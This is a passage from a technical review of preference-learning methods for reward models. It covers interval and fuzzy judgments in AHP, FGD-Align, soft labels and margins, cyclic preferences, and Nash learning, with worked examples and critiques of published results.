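Without centring, pseudo-labels reduced performance by 2.9 to 6.5 points. With centring, they improved it by 0.5 to 1.8 points over a model that used centring alone. Centring had almost no effect by itself, which fits the explanation that it matters only for setting the threshold. For new users, who supplied a few labels after the main training, pseudo-labels added at most 0.6 points, and in one setting they added nothing.

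The benefit also depends on which models wrote the unlabelled responses. In a separate test with 20% of the human labels reversed, pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 3.2 points over a baseline of 81.5% when the same language models had written the labelled and unlabelled responses. The gain shrank to 2.1 points when half the unlabelled responses came from other models, and to 0.7 when all of them did. Xu and colleagues also found that PerSPL's lead over a rival method grew as they reversed more labels, reaching 6.7 points when half were reversed. That is weak evidence for pseudo-labels, because labels reversed half the time are random, so neither method could have learned anything about users from them.

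Unlabelled responses contain no information about what anyone prefers, but they can help a model place the boundary between good and bad responses more sensibly by showing it what typical responses look like. Some methods also use a measure of similarity to infer preferences. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* labels a pair of robot recordings by matching them with recordings that people have already compared and carrying the preferences over. If two recordings look alike but differ in the one respect that people care about, the method will copy the wrong preference.

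Developers can test any of these methods on their own data by hiding some of the human comparisons, inferring them from the rest and counting how many inferences match the hidden comparisons. They should hide pairs that are far apart in the comparison graph as well as close ones, since the errors of a chain are largest at its ends. The test needs no extra annotation and, unlike a consistency index, can detect a bad chain.

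## The view that judgments should be given as ranges

Consistency indices and completion methods treat every answer as an exact number. When a panel member says one supplier is three times as good as another, the analyst writes 3 in the matrix, although they might have accepted anything from 2 to 4. Some decision analysts think much of the inconsistency in judgment matrices comes from recording answers more precisely than people meant them. They let people answer with a range, such as "between two and four times as good", and look for weights whose ratios fall within all the ranges.

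The panel that gave ratios of 2, 3 and 4 for suppliers X, Y and Z was inconsistent because 2 × 3 is 6, not 4. If its members had instead answered 1.5 to 2.5, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5, the first two ranges would imply that X is between 3 and 10 times as good as Z. That overlaps with the third range, so the answers would be consistent. Ranges also help the judge whose honest answers were 6, 6 and 36 on a scale that stops at 9, because "at least 9 times as good" is true and fits the other two answers.

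Even a record of only which response won is a range, since it places the winner's odds over the loser above 1. If A beats B and B beats C, the odds of A over C must also be above 1. A transitive triad of wins therefore always passes the test, and a cycle always fails. The test does not need the arbitrary strengths that consistency indices require.

### From ranges to weights

In *Uncertainty and rank order in the analytic hierarchy process* (1987), Saaty and Vargas attached a range to each comparison and estimated the probability that two options would change places in the ranking. A table of such ranges is called an interval judgment matrix. Finding every set of weights that the eigenvector method could produce from such a matrix is much harder. Five options have ten comparisons, and if each range contains five values from Saaty's scale, choosing one value from each range gives almost ten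 million possible matrices. According to Salo and Hämäläinen's *Interactive Decision Support Through Interval Judgments*, Saaty and Vargas concluded that the task was practically intractable.

Arbel (1989) avoided the eigenvectors by treating each range as a pair of limits on the weights. If A is between 2 and 4 times as good as B, then

2 × w(B) ≤ w(A) ≤ 4 × w(B).

These are linear inequalities, so the weights that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides. Salo and Hämäläinen showed how to use linear programming to get a range for each option's weight from this region. The analyst finds the largest and smallest weights that A can have without breaking any inequality, then does the same for the other options.

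Suppose a judge says that A is 2 to 4 times as good as B, B is 2 to 4 times as good as C, and A is 3 to 5 times as good as C. The first two answers imply that A is 4 to 16 times as good as C, which combined with the third leaves only 4 to 5. That limits each of the other two ratios to between 2 and 2.5. If the weights sum to 100%, A gets 57.1–62.5%, B gets 25.0–29.4% and C gets 11.8–14.3%. These ranges don't overlap, so the judge has ranked all three options without giving an exact ratio.

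The method can also reduce the number of questions people need to answer. In Salo and Hämäläinen's example, a buyer compares three cars on cost, performance and style, using statements such as "at least six times better" and "at most three times better". After a few statements about the importance of the criteria, the Porsche has a weight of 0.46 to 0.71, the Honda 0.15 to 0.33 and the Chevrolet 0.08 to 0.31. The buyer can stop answering questions at this point because the Porsche ranks first under any weights that fit the answers, even though the order of the other two cars is still undecided.

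### When the ranges contradict each other

If the judge had said that A is 1 to 3 times as good as C, no weights would fit, because the other two answers imply that A is at least 4 times as good. The three answers would contradict each other whichever values in the ranges the judge meant.

Salo and Hämäläinen's software prevents such contradictions. Before each answer, it calculates the range implied by the earlier answers, and it rejects a new range that does not overlap with that one. But this gives the first answers priority. If the judge compared A with B incorrectly, the software will reject a correct answer about A and C. It also keeps no record of the conflict, which might have helped the analyst decide which comparisons to check.

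An alternative is to measure how far the ranges are from fitting together. Arbel and Vargas (2005), in *Interval Judgments and Euclidean Centers*, formulated an optimisation problem that has a solution even when the ranges conflict, and the sign of the result shows whether they do. A simpler measure is the smallest factor by which every range must be stretched at both ends for one set of weights to fit them all. In the example that factor is 1.10, the cube root of 4/3. It lowers the bottom of the first two ranges from 2 to 1.82 and raises the top of the third from 3 to 3.30, which is 1.82 squared.

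When judgments are given as ranges, the judge still has to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate, and does so by choosing the width of each range. If the top of every range is twice its bottom, some weights will fit a triad whenever the cycle sum of the ranges' midpoints, taken on a logarithmic scale, is at most 1.04. Saaty's 10% limit allows 1.02, so the two rules are almost identical for three options. Ranges have the advantage of letting the judge be strict about one comparison and vague about another. However, a judge who answers "between 1/9 and 9" every time provides no useful information, even though the answers are never inconsistent.

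### A range in the reward loss

A reward model can learn from ranges with a small change to its loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 2 to 4 correspond to a score gap of ln 2 to ln 4, or 0.69 to 1.39. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). One suitable penalty is

max(0, 0.69 − d)² + max(0, d − 1.39)².

The penalty is 0.48 when the scores are equal, zero for any gap inside the range, and 0.38 when the gap is 2. The ordinary loss for a win keeps falling as the gap widens.

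The upper limit also prevents the infinite scores that a chain of single wins produces. If annotators put the odds for each step from A to B to C to D between 2 and 4, the gap between the scores of A and D must lie between 2.08 and 4.16, which corresponds to odds between 8 and 64. When ranges conflict, the penalty spreads the misfit across the comparisons. For the contradictory triad, the best scores give odds of 1.82, 1.82 and 3.30, the same values that stretching the ranges produced.

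The drawback of ranges is that the loss no longer has a single best solution, because any scores inside the ranges fit the training data equally well. Hard limits can also make training difficult. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that confining scores to fixed intervals can stall optimisation, and uses a sloping constraint instead.

Using "two to four times better" as the odds in the Bradley–Terry formula treats strength of preference as a share of votes. This assumes that stronger preferences are also more widely shared, which is false for the MultiPref pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

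### Fuzzy numbers

*Preference Programming*, a review of these methods, notes that the upper and lower bounds of a range are themselves exact numbers. A judge who answers "2 to 4" probably doesn't think that 3.99 is acceptable and 4.01 is impossible.

Fuzzy numbers replace the sharp edges of a range with a gradual change in plausibility. A triangular fuzzy number consists of a lowest value, a most plausible value and a highest value. For (6, 8, 9), plausibility rises in a straight line from 0 at 6 to 1 at 8, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 9, so 7 and 8.5 are each half plausible. These degrees are not probabilities and needn't add up to 1. To get a single number, analysts often take the centroid, which is the average of the three values (7.67 here).

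An intuitionistic fuzzy judgment records support and opposition as separate numbers between 0 and 1. Their sum can't exceed 1, and the remainder is called hesitation. Someone who rates a response 0.4 for support and 0.4 for opposition has mixed feelings about it, with a hesitation of only 0.2. Someone who gives 0.3 and 0.2 is mostly unsure, with a hesitation of 0.5. An ordinary "about the same" label doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference matters for a reward model because a confident tie is evidence that two scores should be close, while "I can't tell" is hardly evidence at all.

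### Saaty's objection

In *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, who invented AHP, and Tran (2007) reject fuzzy versions of the method. They argue that judgments on the 1–9 scale are already fuzzy, since people can choose intermediate values when they are unsure. They also object that making the numbers fuzzier lets software change every judgment at once without asking the judge whether any of the changes is acceptable. The result may be more consistent, but they write that "validity is the goal in decision-making, not consistency".

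They tested this on questions with known answers. An audience of about 30 people compared seven drinks by how much of each Americans consume. Ordinary AHP gave a consistency ratio of 0.022 and estimates close to the official statistics. The fuzzy version searched for better values around the audience's answers and reduced the ratio to 0.017, but six of the seven estimates moved further from the truth. Water's true share, for example, is 0.330; AHP estimated 0.327 and the fuzzy version 0.358. The errors for all seven drinks add up to 0.042 for AHP and 0.104 for the fuzzy version.

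A second example, on the protein content of seven foods, gave more mixed results. Four estimates improved, but the total error still rose from 0.103 to 0.167, mainly because the fuzzy version underestimated the protein in steak.

These examples are good evidence against changing people's answers to make them more consistent, but weaker evidence against ranges, because the audience had agreed on exact answers and the analysts added the fuzziness. Saaty and Tran complain that users of fuzzy AHP never ask people how certain they are, and accept that fuzzy numbers are meant for uncertain judgments. Saaty had also worked on interval judgments twenty years earlier. A few counterexamples can show that fuzzy methods sometimes do harm, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that nobody should ever use them in AHP.

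K. Zhu argued in *Fuzzy analytic hierarchy process* that the rules for calculating with fuzzy numbers conflict with the principles of both fuzzy set theory and AHP, and that there is no generally accepted way to rank the results or check their validity. Fedrizzi and Krejčí replied in *A note on the paper 'Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process'* that Zhu's evidence and reasoning fall far short of proving the methods fallacious. Neither side's case settles whether a range improves a reward model, which depends on whether the width of the range carries information that the middle value lacks.

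### FGD-Align

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply fuzzy group decision making to language model training. It converts each annotator's label into a triangular fuzzy number on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference.

| Label | Fuzzy number | Score gap implied by the middle value |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly better | (0.8, 0.9, 1.0) | 2.20 |
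| A slightly better | (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) | 0.85 |
| Tie | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | 0 |
| B slightly better | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | −0.85 |
| B clearly better | (0.0, 0.1, 0.2) | −2.20 |

The method then combines the labels in four steps:

1. For each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, it estimates a consensus that gives little or no weight to outlying annotators.
2. It sorts the annotators by their distance from that consensus and takes a weighted average of their fuzzy numbers.
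3. It averages the criteria, giving more weight to those with higher agreement (measured by kappa).
4. It takes the centroid of the result, a single number μ between 0 and 1.

With the published settings and four annotators, the second step gives the closest and furthest annotators about 7% of the weight each, and the middle two 42% each. This is a surprising choice for a method meant to protect minority views.

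Finally, μ enters the DPO loss. If d is the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses, the loss for one pair is

−μ ln P(d) − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P(d)), where P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The loss is lowest when P(d) equals μ. Training therefore moves the gap d towards 2.20 for a pair with μ = 0.9 and towards zero for a pair with μ = 0.5, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap.

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MultiPref and tested it on 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement. The table shows how many of the high-agreement pairs each model got right, how far its predictions for the high-disagreement pairs were from 50% on average, and how well its uncertainty separated the two groups (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

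| Method | Correct, of 200 | Mean distance from 50% on disputed pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 145 | 8.0 points | 0.726 |
| DPO | 159 | 10.0 points | 0.751 |
| IPO (a DPO variant) | 168 | 25.2 points | 0.774 |
| SimPO (a DPO variant) | 179 | 40.3 points | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align, exact middle values | 171 | 8.1 points | 0.804 |
| FGD-Align, fuzzy numbers | 180 | 7.9 points | 0.812 |

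FGD-Align is as accurate as SimPO without SimPO's extreme confidence on disputed pairs, and it distinguishes disputed pairs from agreed ones better than the other methods do. But the comparison favours FGD-Align, because the other methods were trained on majority votes, without information about how strong or divided the preferences were.

The last two rows are meant to show that fuzzy numbers are better than exact ones, but the published formulas imply that both should produce identical training targets. Every label extends 0.1 on either side of its middle value m. If the annotators' combined weights are w, the centroid is

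(Σ w(m − 0.1) + Σ wm + Σ w(m + 0.1)) / 3 = Σ wm.

The widths of the fuzzy labels cancel, and they don't affect the weights either. Two labels are as far apart at their edges as in the middle, so the width doesn't change the order of the annotators, and the kappa for each criterion uses only centroids. Widths of 0.01 and 0.09 would give the same μ and the same loss.

The difference between 180 and 171 correct answers must therefore have another cause, such as randomness in training or an unreported difference between the two versions. Nine pairs out of 200 is about 1.4 standard errors if the two models' mistakes are independent. Another comparison in the paper suggests that the test is noisy. On a version of MultiPref labelled by language models, Pan and colleagues compared majority voting with the Borda, Condorcet and Copeland voting rules. With only two responses, all four rules should pick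 the same winner, except where they handle ties or criteria differently. The trained models nevertheless ranged from 157 to 163 correct answers.

FGD-Align keeps most of its gain in AUROC when exact middle values replace the fuzzy numbers, so the gain probably comes from the graded labels. Using different widths for different annotators wouldn't be enough to make the fuzziness matter, because the centroid of any symmetrical fuzzy number is its middle value. The method would also have to give wide answers less weight, or use a loss with a flat region as wide as the answer.

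Treating the same labels as ranges could also reveal contradictions. "Slightly better" covers odds of 1.5 to 4, and "clearly better" covers odds of 4 or more. If A is clearly better than B, and B is clearly better than C, the odds of A over C are at least 16. Labelling A only "slightly better" than C would contradict this, even though the preferences are transitive. Ranges also remove the inconsistency in Amidei's example, where someone finds A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Each tie allows odds of up to 1.5, so the odds of A over C may be as high as 2.25, which is within "slightly better".

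### Asking annotators how unsure they are

The researchers chose the widths of the ranges in FGD-Align, while Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, had annotators set them. Annotators moved one slider for their support of each response and another for their opposition, and the interface displayed the remainder as hesitation. Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five. One group used the sliders, one made binary choices and one used a five-point scale. Each group judged 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets.

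| Measure | Binary | Five-point | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with own answers a week later | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Seconds per example | 45.2 | 52.8 | 38.1 |
| Accuracy of a preference model trained on the data | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.9% |

The sliders do better on every measure, but the first row is not a fair comparison. For the sliders, Du defines agreement as 1 − S/(k(k − 1)), where k is the number of annotators and S is the sum of the distances between all pairs of annotators. There are only k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the formula subtracts half the average distance. The largest possible distance is 1, so agreement cannot fall below 0.5.

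Random answers score even higher. Support, opposition and hesitation add up to 1, so each answer is a point in an equilateral triangle whose sides have length 1 under Du's distance measure. The average distance between two random points in such a triangle is (4 + 3 ln 3)/20, or about 0.365, so annotators who moved the sliders at random would have an agreement of 1 − 0.365/2, or about 0.82. This is above the reported average of 0.79, so either the annotators agreed less than they would by chance, which is hard to believe, or Du calculated the figures in some other way. Random binary labels agree half the time, so 0.67 with binary labels may well indicate more agreement than 0.79 with sliders.

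Du finds a correlation of −0.73 between hesitation and annotation quality, but the formula for quality includes hesitation with a negative sign, which builds in some of the correlation. One of the formulas for combining judgments also seems to be misprinted, because it would return 0.2 if every annotator gave a response 0.8 for support.

The time saved and the higher accuracy of the trained model don't depend on the agreement formula. If these gains are real, annotators find it easier to admit doubt than to force a choice. But different people used each method, and each group had five people, so a couple of fast or careful annotators could explain the differences. A stronger test would have the same annotators use all three methods in random order, then compare how well each set of labels predicts new binary choices by other people.

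### Fuzzy AHP for judge models

A judge model can also report its uncertainty. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had judge models compare the importance of criteria in pairs on Saaty's scale and state their confidence in each comparison. The program converts each answer to a triangular fuzzy number, which it makes narrower when confidence is higher. For example, (2, 3, 4) shrinks to (2.5, 3, 3.5) at a confidence of 0.5 and becomes exactly 3 at full confidence.

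The width of a range affects the result here, unlike in FGD-Align, because AHP uses ratios. The reciprocal of (2, 3, 4) is (1/4, 1/3, 1/2), which is not symmetrical, and its centroid is 0.36 instead of 0.33. Uncertainty therefore moves a little weight towards the less important criterion. With two criteria and a ratio of 3, the more important one has a weight of 0.75 under exact AHP and 0.743 under the fuzzy version at zero confidence.

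The improvements in accuracy were also small. He and colleagues used 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons with known answers. With scores from 1 to 10, the judge model gpt-oss-20b chose correctly on 433 pairs when it scored responses directly, 462 with exact AHP and 467 with fuzzy AHP. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 470, 499 and 502. Nearly all the gain came from splitting the judgment into criteria, and fuzziness added 3 to 5 pairs. Fuzziness helped Qwen3.5-9B most on this scale, raising its accuracy from 81.4% with exact AHP to 83.6%, but direct scoring reached 82.7%. For the strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, direct scoring was 87.4% accurate and beat both versions of AHP.

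He and colleagues also combined the direct and AHP scores in a method called DualJudge. It gives the AHP score a weight of exp(−7 × consistency ratio), so that score gets all the weight when the matrix is perfectly consistent and about half when the ratio is at Saaty's limit of 0.1. With fuzzy AHP, DualJudge raised gpt-oss-20b to 77.6%, about 2 points above fuzzy AHP alone.

### Soft labels and weak preferences

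Developers can record uncertainty without fuzzy numbers by training on a probability instead of a definite win. If seven of ten annotators prefer A, the label is 0.7. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls these soft labels and describes an existing method, conservative DPO, that trains on them with the same loss as FGD-Align. The paper argues that this loss handles weak preferences badly.

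Suppose the label for A over B is 0.55 and the language model's implicit rewards already give A a 90% chance of winning. Conservative DPO treats the label as evidence that the gap between the two rewards should be small, so it shrinks the gap. The paper's alternative, geometric DPO, multiplies the gap inside the loss by 2p − 1, where p is the label. With p = 0.55 the factor is 0.1, so training still pushes the model towards A, but only weakly. With a label of 0.5 the factor is zero, and the comparison has no effect on training.

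Whether conservative or geometric DPO is the better choice depends on what the label means. A score of 0.55 from a thousand annotators is strong evidence for a small gap, so it makes sense to enforce that gap, as conservative DPO does. One annotator's "slightly better" is weak evidence for a gap of unknown size, especially as people in the ChatGPT-history retest often failed to repeat such preferences, so geometric DPO suits it better. Unlike a single number, a range can show which case applies, because it would be narrow for the thousand annotators and wide for the one.

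The paper illustrates its criticism with a simulation of 100 possible actions, in which the training data had a peak among low-reward actions. Conservative DPO matched the data accurately, but its most probable action was still a low-reward one, while ordinary and geometric DPO made a high-reward action the most probable. Conservative DPO's result is a problem for a language model that always picks its most probable response, but accurate probabilities are an advantage for a separate reward model. In the paper's experiments with language models, geometric averaging consistently beat the alternatives, most clearly when most labels were moderately confident. However, the soft labels came from a language model, not from people.

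### Margins

A margin uses the strength of a preference to set a minimum gap. The loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(−(d − m))),

where m is the margin. With m = 1, a gap of 1 has the same loss that a gap of 0 would have without a margin. Unlike a range, a margin has no upper limit, so the loss always rewards a wider gap.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that taking margins from annotators' ratings helped Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness, particularly when the two responses were easy to tell apart. Later work found that multiplying the whole loss by the strength of the preference worked better. Both approaches need a number for that strength, but annotators who agree on which response is better may still use the rating scale differently.

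Chittepu and colleagues instead show the annotator two preferences, A over B and C over D, and ask which is stronger. The loss uses the reward gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. The program holds that gap fixed during each update, since the model could otherwise reduce its loss by reversing the weaker preference. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 decision analysis method that builds a numerical scale from people's comparisons of differences.

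In the experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, where language models had scored the responses. Those scores determined which preferences were treated as stronger. One version sampled pairs of preferences at random, while the other compared each preference with the same number of weaker ones. A larger reward model chose the winners in the last column.

| Treatment of strength | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Correlation with true strength | Win rate against plain DPO |
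|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Inferred margin, random pairs | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |
| Inferred margin, equal numbers | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |

The 80% accuracy in the last row doesn't come from information about strength. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the answers about which preference was stronger with random ones, accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that the sampling method explains the gain. The random-pairs version did get worse with random answers, so the real answers helped there, improving the model's responses but not its ability to pick the winner of a pair.

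In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger in a sample of 5,000. The random-pairs version won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, while the version that used margins from scores won 56.9%. No people took part in either experiment. An annotator would have to read two prompts and four responses to answer one question, and these results don't show how consistently people could do that.

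### Ordinal reward models

Another approach puts the range in the reward model's output. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale instead of a single score. The chance that response A beats response B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Suppose the scale has three levels. From lowest to highest, A's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and B's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A then has the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, and the two are equal with probability 0.29.

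The paper presents a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty and one with two peaks as a sign that annotators disagree. But the model trains on definite wins, and the loss counts equal ratings as failures. For any single pair, the loss is lowest when the winner is certain to get a higher rating than the loser. The distribution stays wide only to the extent that similar responses win some comparisons and lose others, so its width results from conflicting labels and doesn't measure how unsure any annotator was.

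Some of the training data also had labels of good, normal or bad, which the model uses to concentrate probability in the matching part of the scale. Each label is a form of interval judgment about a single response, and the labels give scores an absolute meaning that Bradley–Terry scores lack. They made little difference to accuracy, changing the average over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes.

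## The view that cycles reflect real preferences

Deleting judgments to break a cycle makes sense if the cycle is a mistake, but some researchers think many cycles reflect real preferences. People weigh several attributes of a response, and the attribute that decides one comparison may not decide the next. Raheja and Pochhi give this as the reason human preferences form cycles. If they are right, each deleted judgment correctly recorded what someone would choose, and a reward model trained on the repaired data will predict some of that person's choices wrongly.

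### Tversky's gambles

The classic evidence comes from Amos Tversky, whose 1969 experiment set out to produce cycles on purpose. He asked students to choose between pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

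The students saw each prize as a number but each chance only as a shaded slice of a circle, so neighbouring chances looked almost the same. Tversky expected them to ignore the small difference in chance and take the larger prize, preferring gamble a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chance between a and e is obvious, so he expected them to choose e over a, which completes a cycle. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. By his analysis, six of the eight formed the predicted cycle.

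Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a stricter statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight participants. Even Tversky's count doesn't show how common such cycles are, because he had selected his participants.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in 2011. Someone may have a transitive ranking at every moment but change it from one occasion to the next. If the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B come to mind equally often, that person will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, just like the three annotators. There is a limit to what changing rankings can explain, though. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so

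P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Only a sum above 2 rules out a mixture of transitive rankings. When Regenwetter and his colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with new participants, such mixtures could explain most of the data.

Tversky's result therefore shows at most that carefully designed options can lead some people into cycles. Chatbot responses differ in many more ways than his gambles, which gives people more chances to switch which attribute they judge by, but nobody designs the responses to cause this switching.

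### A cycle from three attributes

A person can produce a cycle by applying one simple rule without error. Suppose someone rates three responses from 1 to 3 on three attributes:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A person who prefers whichever response is better on most attributes will prefer A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and clarity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. If the attributes are weighted equally, however, the three responses tie.

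The two rules treat the size of a difference differently. A beats B by 1 point on accuracy and 1 on brevity but loses by 2 on clarity. Both rules add up a function f of these differences:

preference for A over B = f(1) + f(−2) + f(1).

With equal weights, f is the difference itself, and the sum is 0. Counting attributes replaces each difference with +1 or −1, so the sum is +1 and A wins. Someone who particularly dislikes large shortcomings might square each difference and keep its sign. The sum is then 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, so B beats A, and the whole cycle reverses. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, a rule of this kind is transitive for all possible ratings only if f is proportional to the difference.

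The ranking on accuracy is A–B–C, on clarity B–C–A and on brevity C–A–B. These match the three annotators' rankings, so one cannot tell from a set of votes whether it came from one person who chooses the option that is better on more attributes or from three people who each care about a single attribute.

Economists have a standard argument that cyclic preferences are unreasonable even when they are real. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a cent to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C, and would end up with C again, three cents poorer. Whether this matters for a reward model depends on its purpose. The model should represent the cycle if it has to predict which of two responses a person will choose, but the tie under equal weights may be the better description if it has to find the response that serves the person best.

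### Embeddings that can represent cycles

A single score cannot represent a cycle, so *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* replaces it with a short list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version of this general preference model, response i has two numbers, a(i) and b(i), and

log-odds of i over j = a(i) × b(j) − b(i) × a(j).

Swapping the responses changes only the sign. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a(i) − a(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

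We can also picture each embedding as an arrow from the origin. The log-odds that i beats j are then the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j, so each response is preferred to those less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the annotators' cycle, with odds of 2 to 1 at every step.

A network that takes both responses as input can also represent cycles, but it needs 45 passes to compare every pair among ten responses, and its output may depend on the order of the two responses. The general preference model processes each response once, so it needs only ten passes.

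This model correctly predicted 100% of preferences in the artificial cycles built from ratings on different criteria, against 50.0% to 62.9% for Bradley–Terry. The researchers trained and tested both models on the same dataset, but used different pairs for testing. Any ranking without ties gets two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry's accuracy should be compared with 67%, although the researchers describe it as random guessing. The experiment confirms that embeddings can represent cycles.

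### Nash learning

If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response for a language model to aim at. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different target. They look for a language model π that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′),

where P(π over π′) is the average probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The solution is called a Nash equilibrium, and no rival beats it more than half the time on average. For the person who counts attributes, a language model that always gives response A would lose every comparison with one that always gives C. A model that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival.

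During training, the language model generates one response and a rival model generates another. In one version of this method, the rival is a blend of the language model's current and original versions. A separate preference model then estimates the probability that the first response would be preferred, and that probability is the reward.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution is more stable than maximising a score. In their example, three groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, and their combined preferences form a cycle. A language model that maximises the Bradley–Terry score always gives the same response, and a small change in the group sizes makes it switch entirely to another. The Nash solution gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and these shares change smoothly with the group sizes. Munos and colleagues leave open whether individual people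 have cyclic preferences, since cycles produced by pooling people's preferences are enough for their argument.

The target's drawback is that it prepares the language model for the worst possible rival. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, question whether this pessimistic target suits language models, which don't face an adversary in ordinary use. They also find that when preferences are nearly consistent, the first round of a natural training procedure gives almost the same result as ordinary RLHF, with each response's reward equal to its average log-odds of being preferred to the original model's responses. The second round adds a correction for the inconsistent part of the preferences, and later rounds change little. A developer whose data contain few cycles would therefore gain little from Nash learning, and would get most of that gain in two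 rounds.

### Splitting preferences into scores and cycles

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* combines the two kinds of model. Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model gives each response both a score and an embedding, and sets

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic term,

where the cyclic term comes from the embeddings. One motive is that two-number embeddings cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all its members. The arrows of a cycle must go all the way round the circle, while any one arrow beats only those on one side of it. A high score for the fourth response solves the problem immediately. Embeddings of four numbers also solve it. The paper argues that no fixed number is enough for every cycle, but the proof considers only one arrangement of the arrows, and the paper's own four-number construction works for a cycle of any length.

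The split is easy to calculate for a single triad. Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A. Each response's score is its average log-odds against all three responses, counting 0 against itself, which gives 0.33 for A and −0.17 for both B and C. The differences between these scores account for 0.5, 0 and −0.5 of the three log-odds, leaving 1.0 for each pair. This remainder is a third of the cycle sum, which is also how far logarithmic least squares misses each answer in a triad.

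HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, does this calculation for any comparison graph, including one with missing pairs. It finds the scores by least squares, then divides the remainder into inconsistency within triads and inconsistency that appears only around longer loops. The loop of four responses with three 3-to-1 preferences and a tie has no complete triads, so all its inconsistency is of the second kind.

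HodgeRank calculates its split from recorded comparisons, so the remainder cannot contain any overall ranking. HRC learns both parts at once, and it separates them fully only if the embeddings average to zero. In the HRC model based on Gemma-2B, they averaged (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for embeddings of length 1. The supposedly cyclic part therefore also ranks responses, as the paper acknowledges, and its size does not measure the amount of cyclic preference in the data. Developers could estimate that amount by applying HodgeRank to the trained model's predictions.

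### Do the gains come from cycles?

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses, and RewardBench 2, where it usually picks the best of four. The general preference models and HRC used the same kinds of training data and base networks.

| Benchmark and base network | Bradley–Terry | Embeddings of 2 numbers | Embeddings of 4 numbers | HRC (score plus 2 numbers) |
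|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B, original test | 74.9% | 80.3% | 80.4% | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B, HRC paper's test | 79.8% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama-8B, original test | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-8B, HRC paper's test | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.0% |

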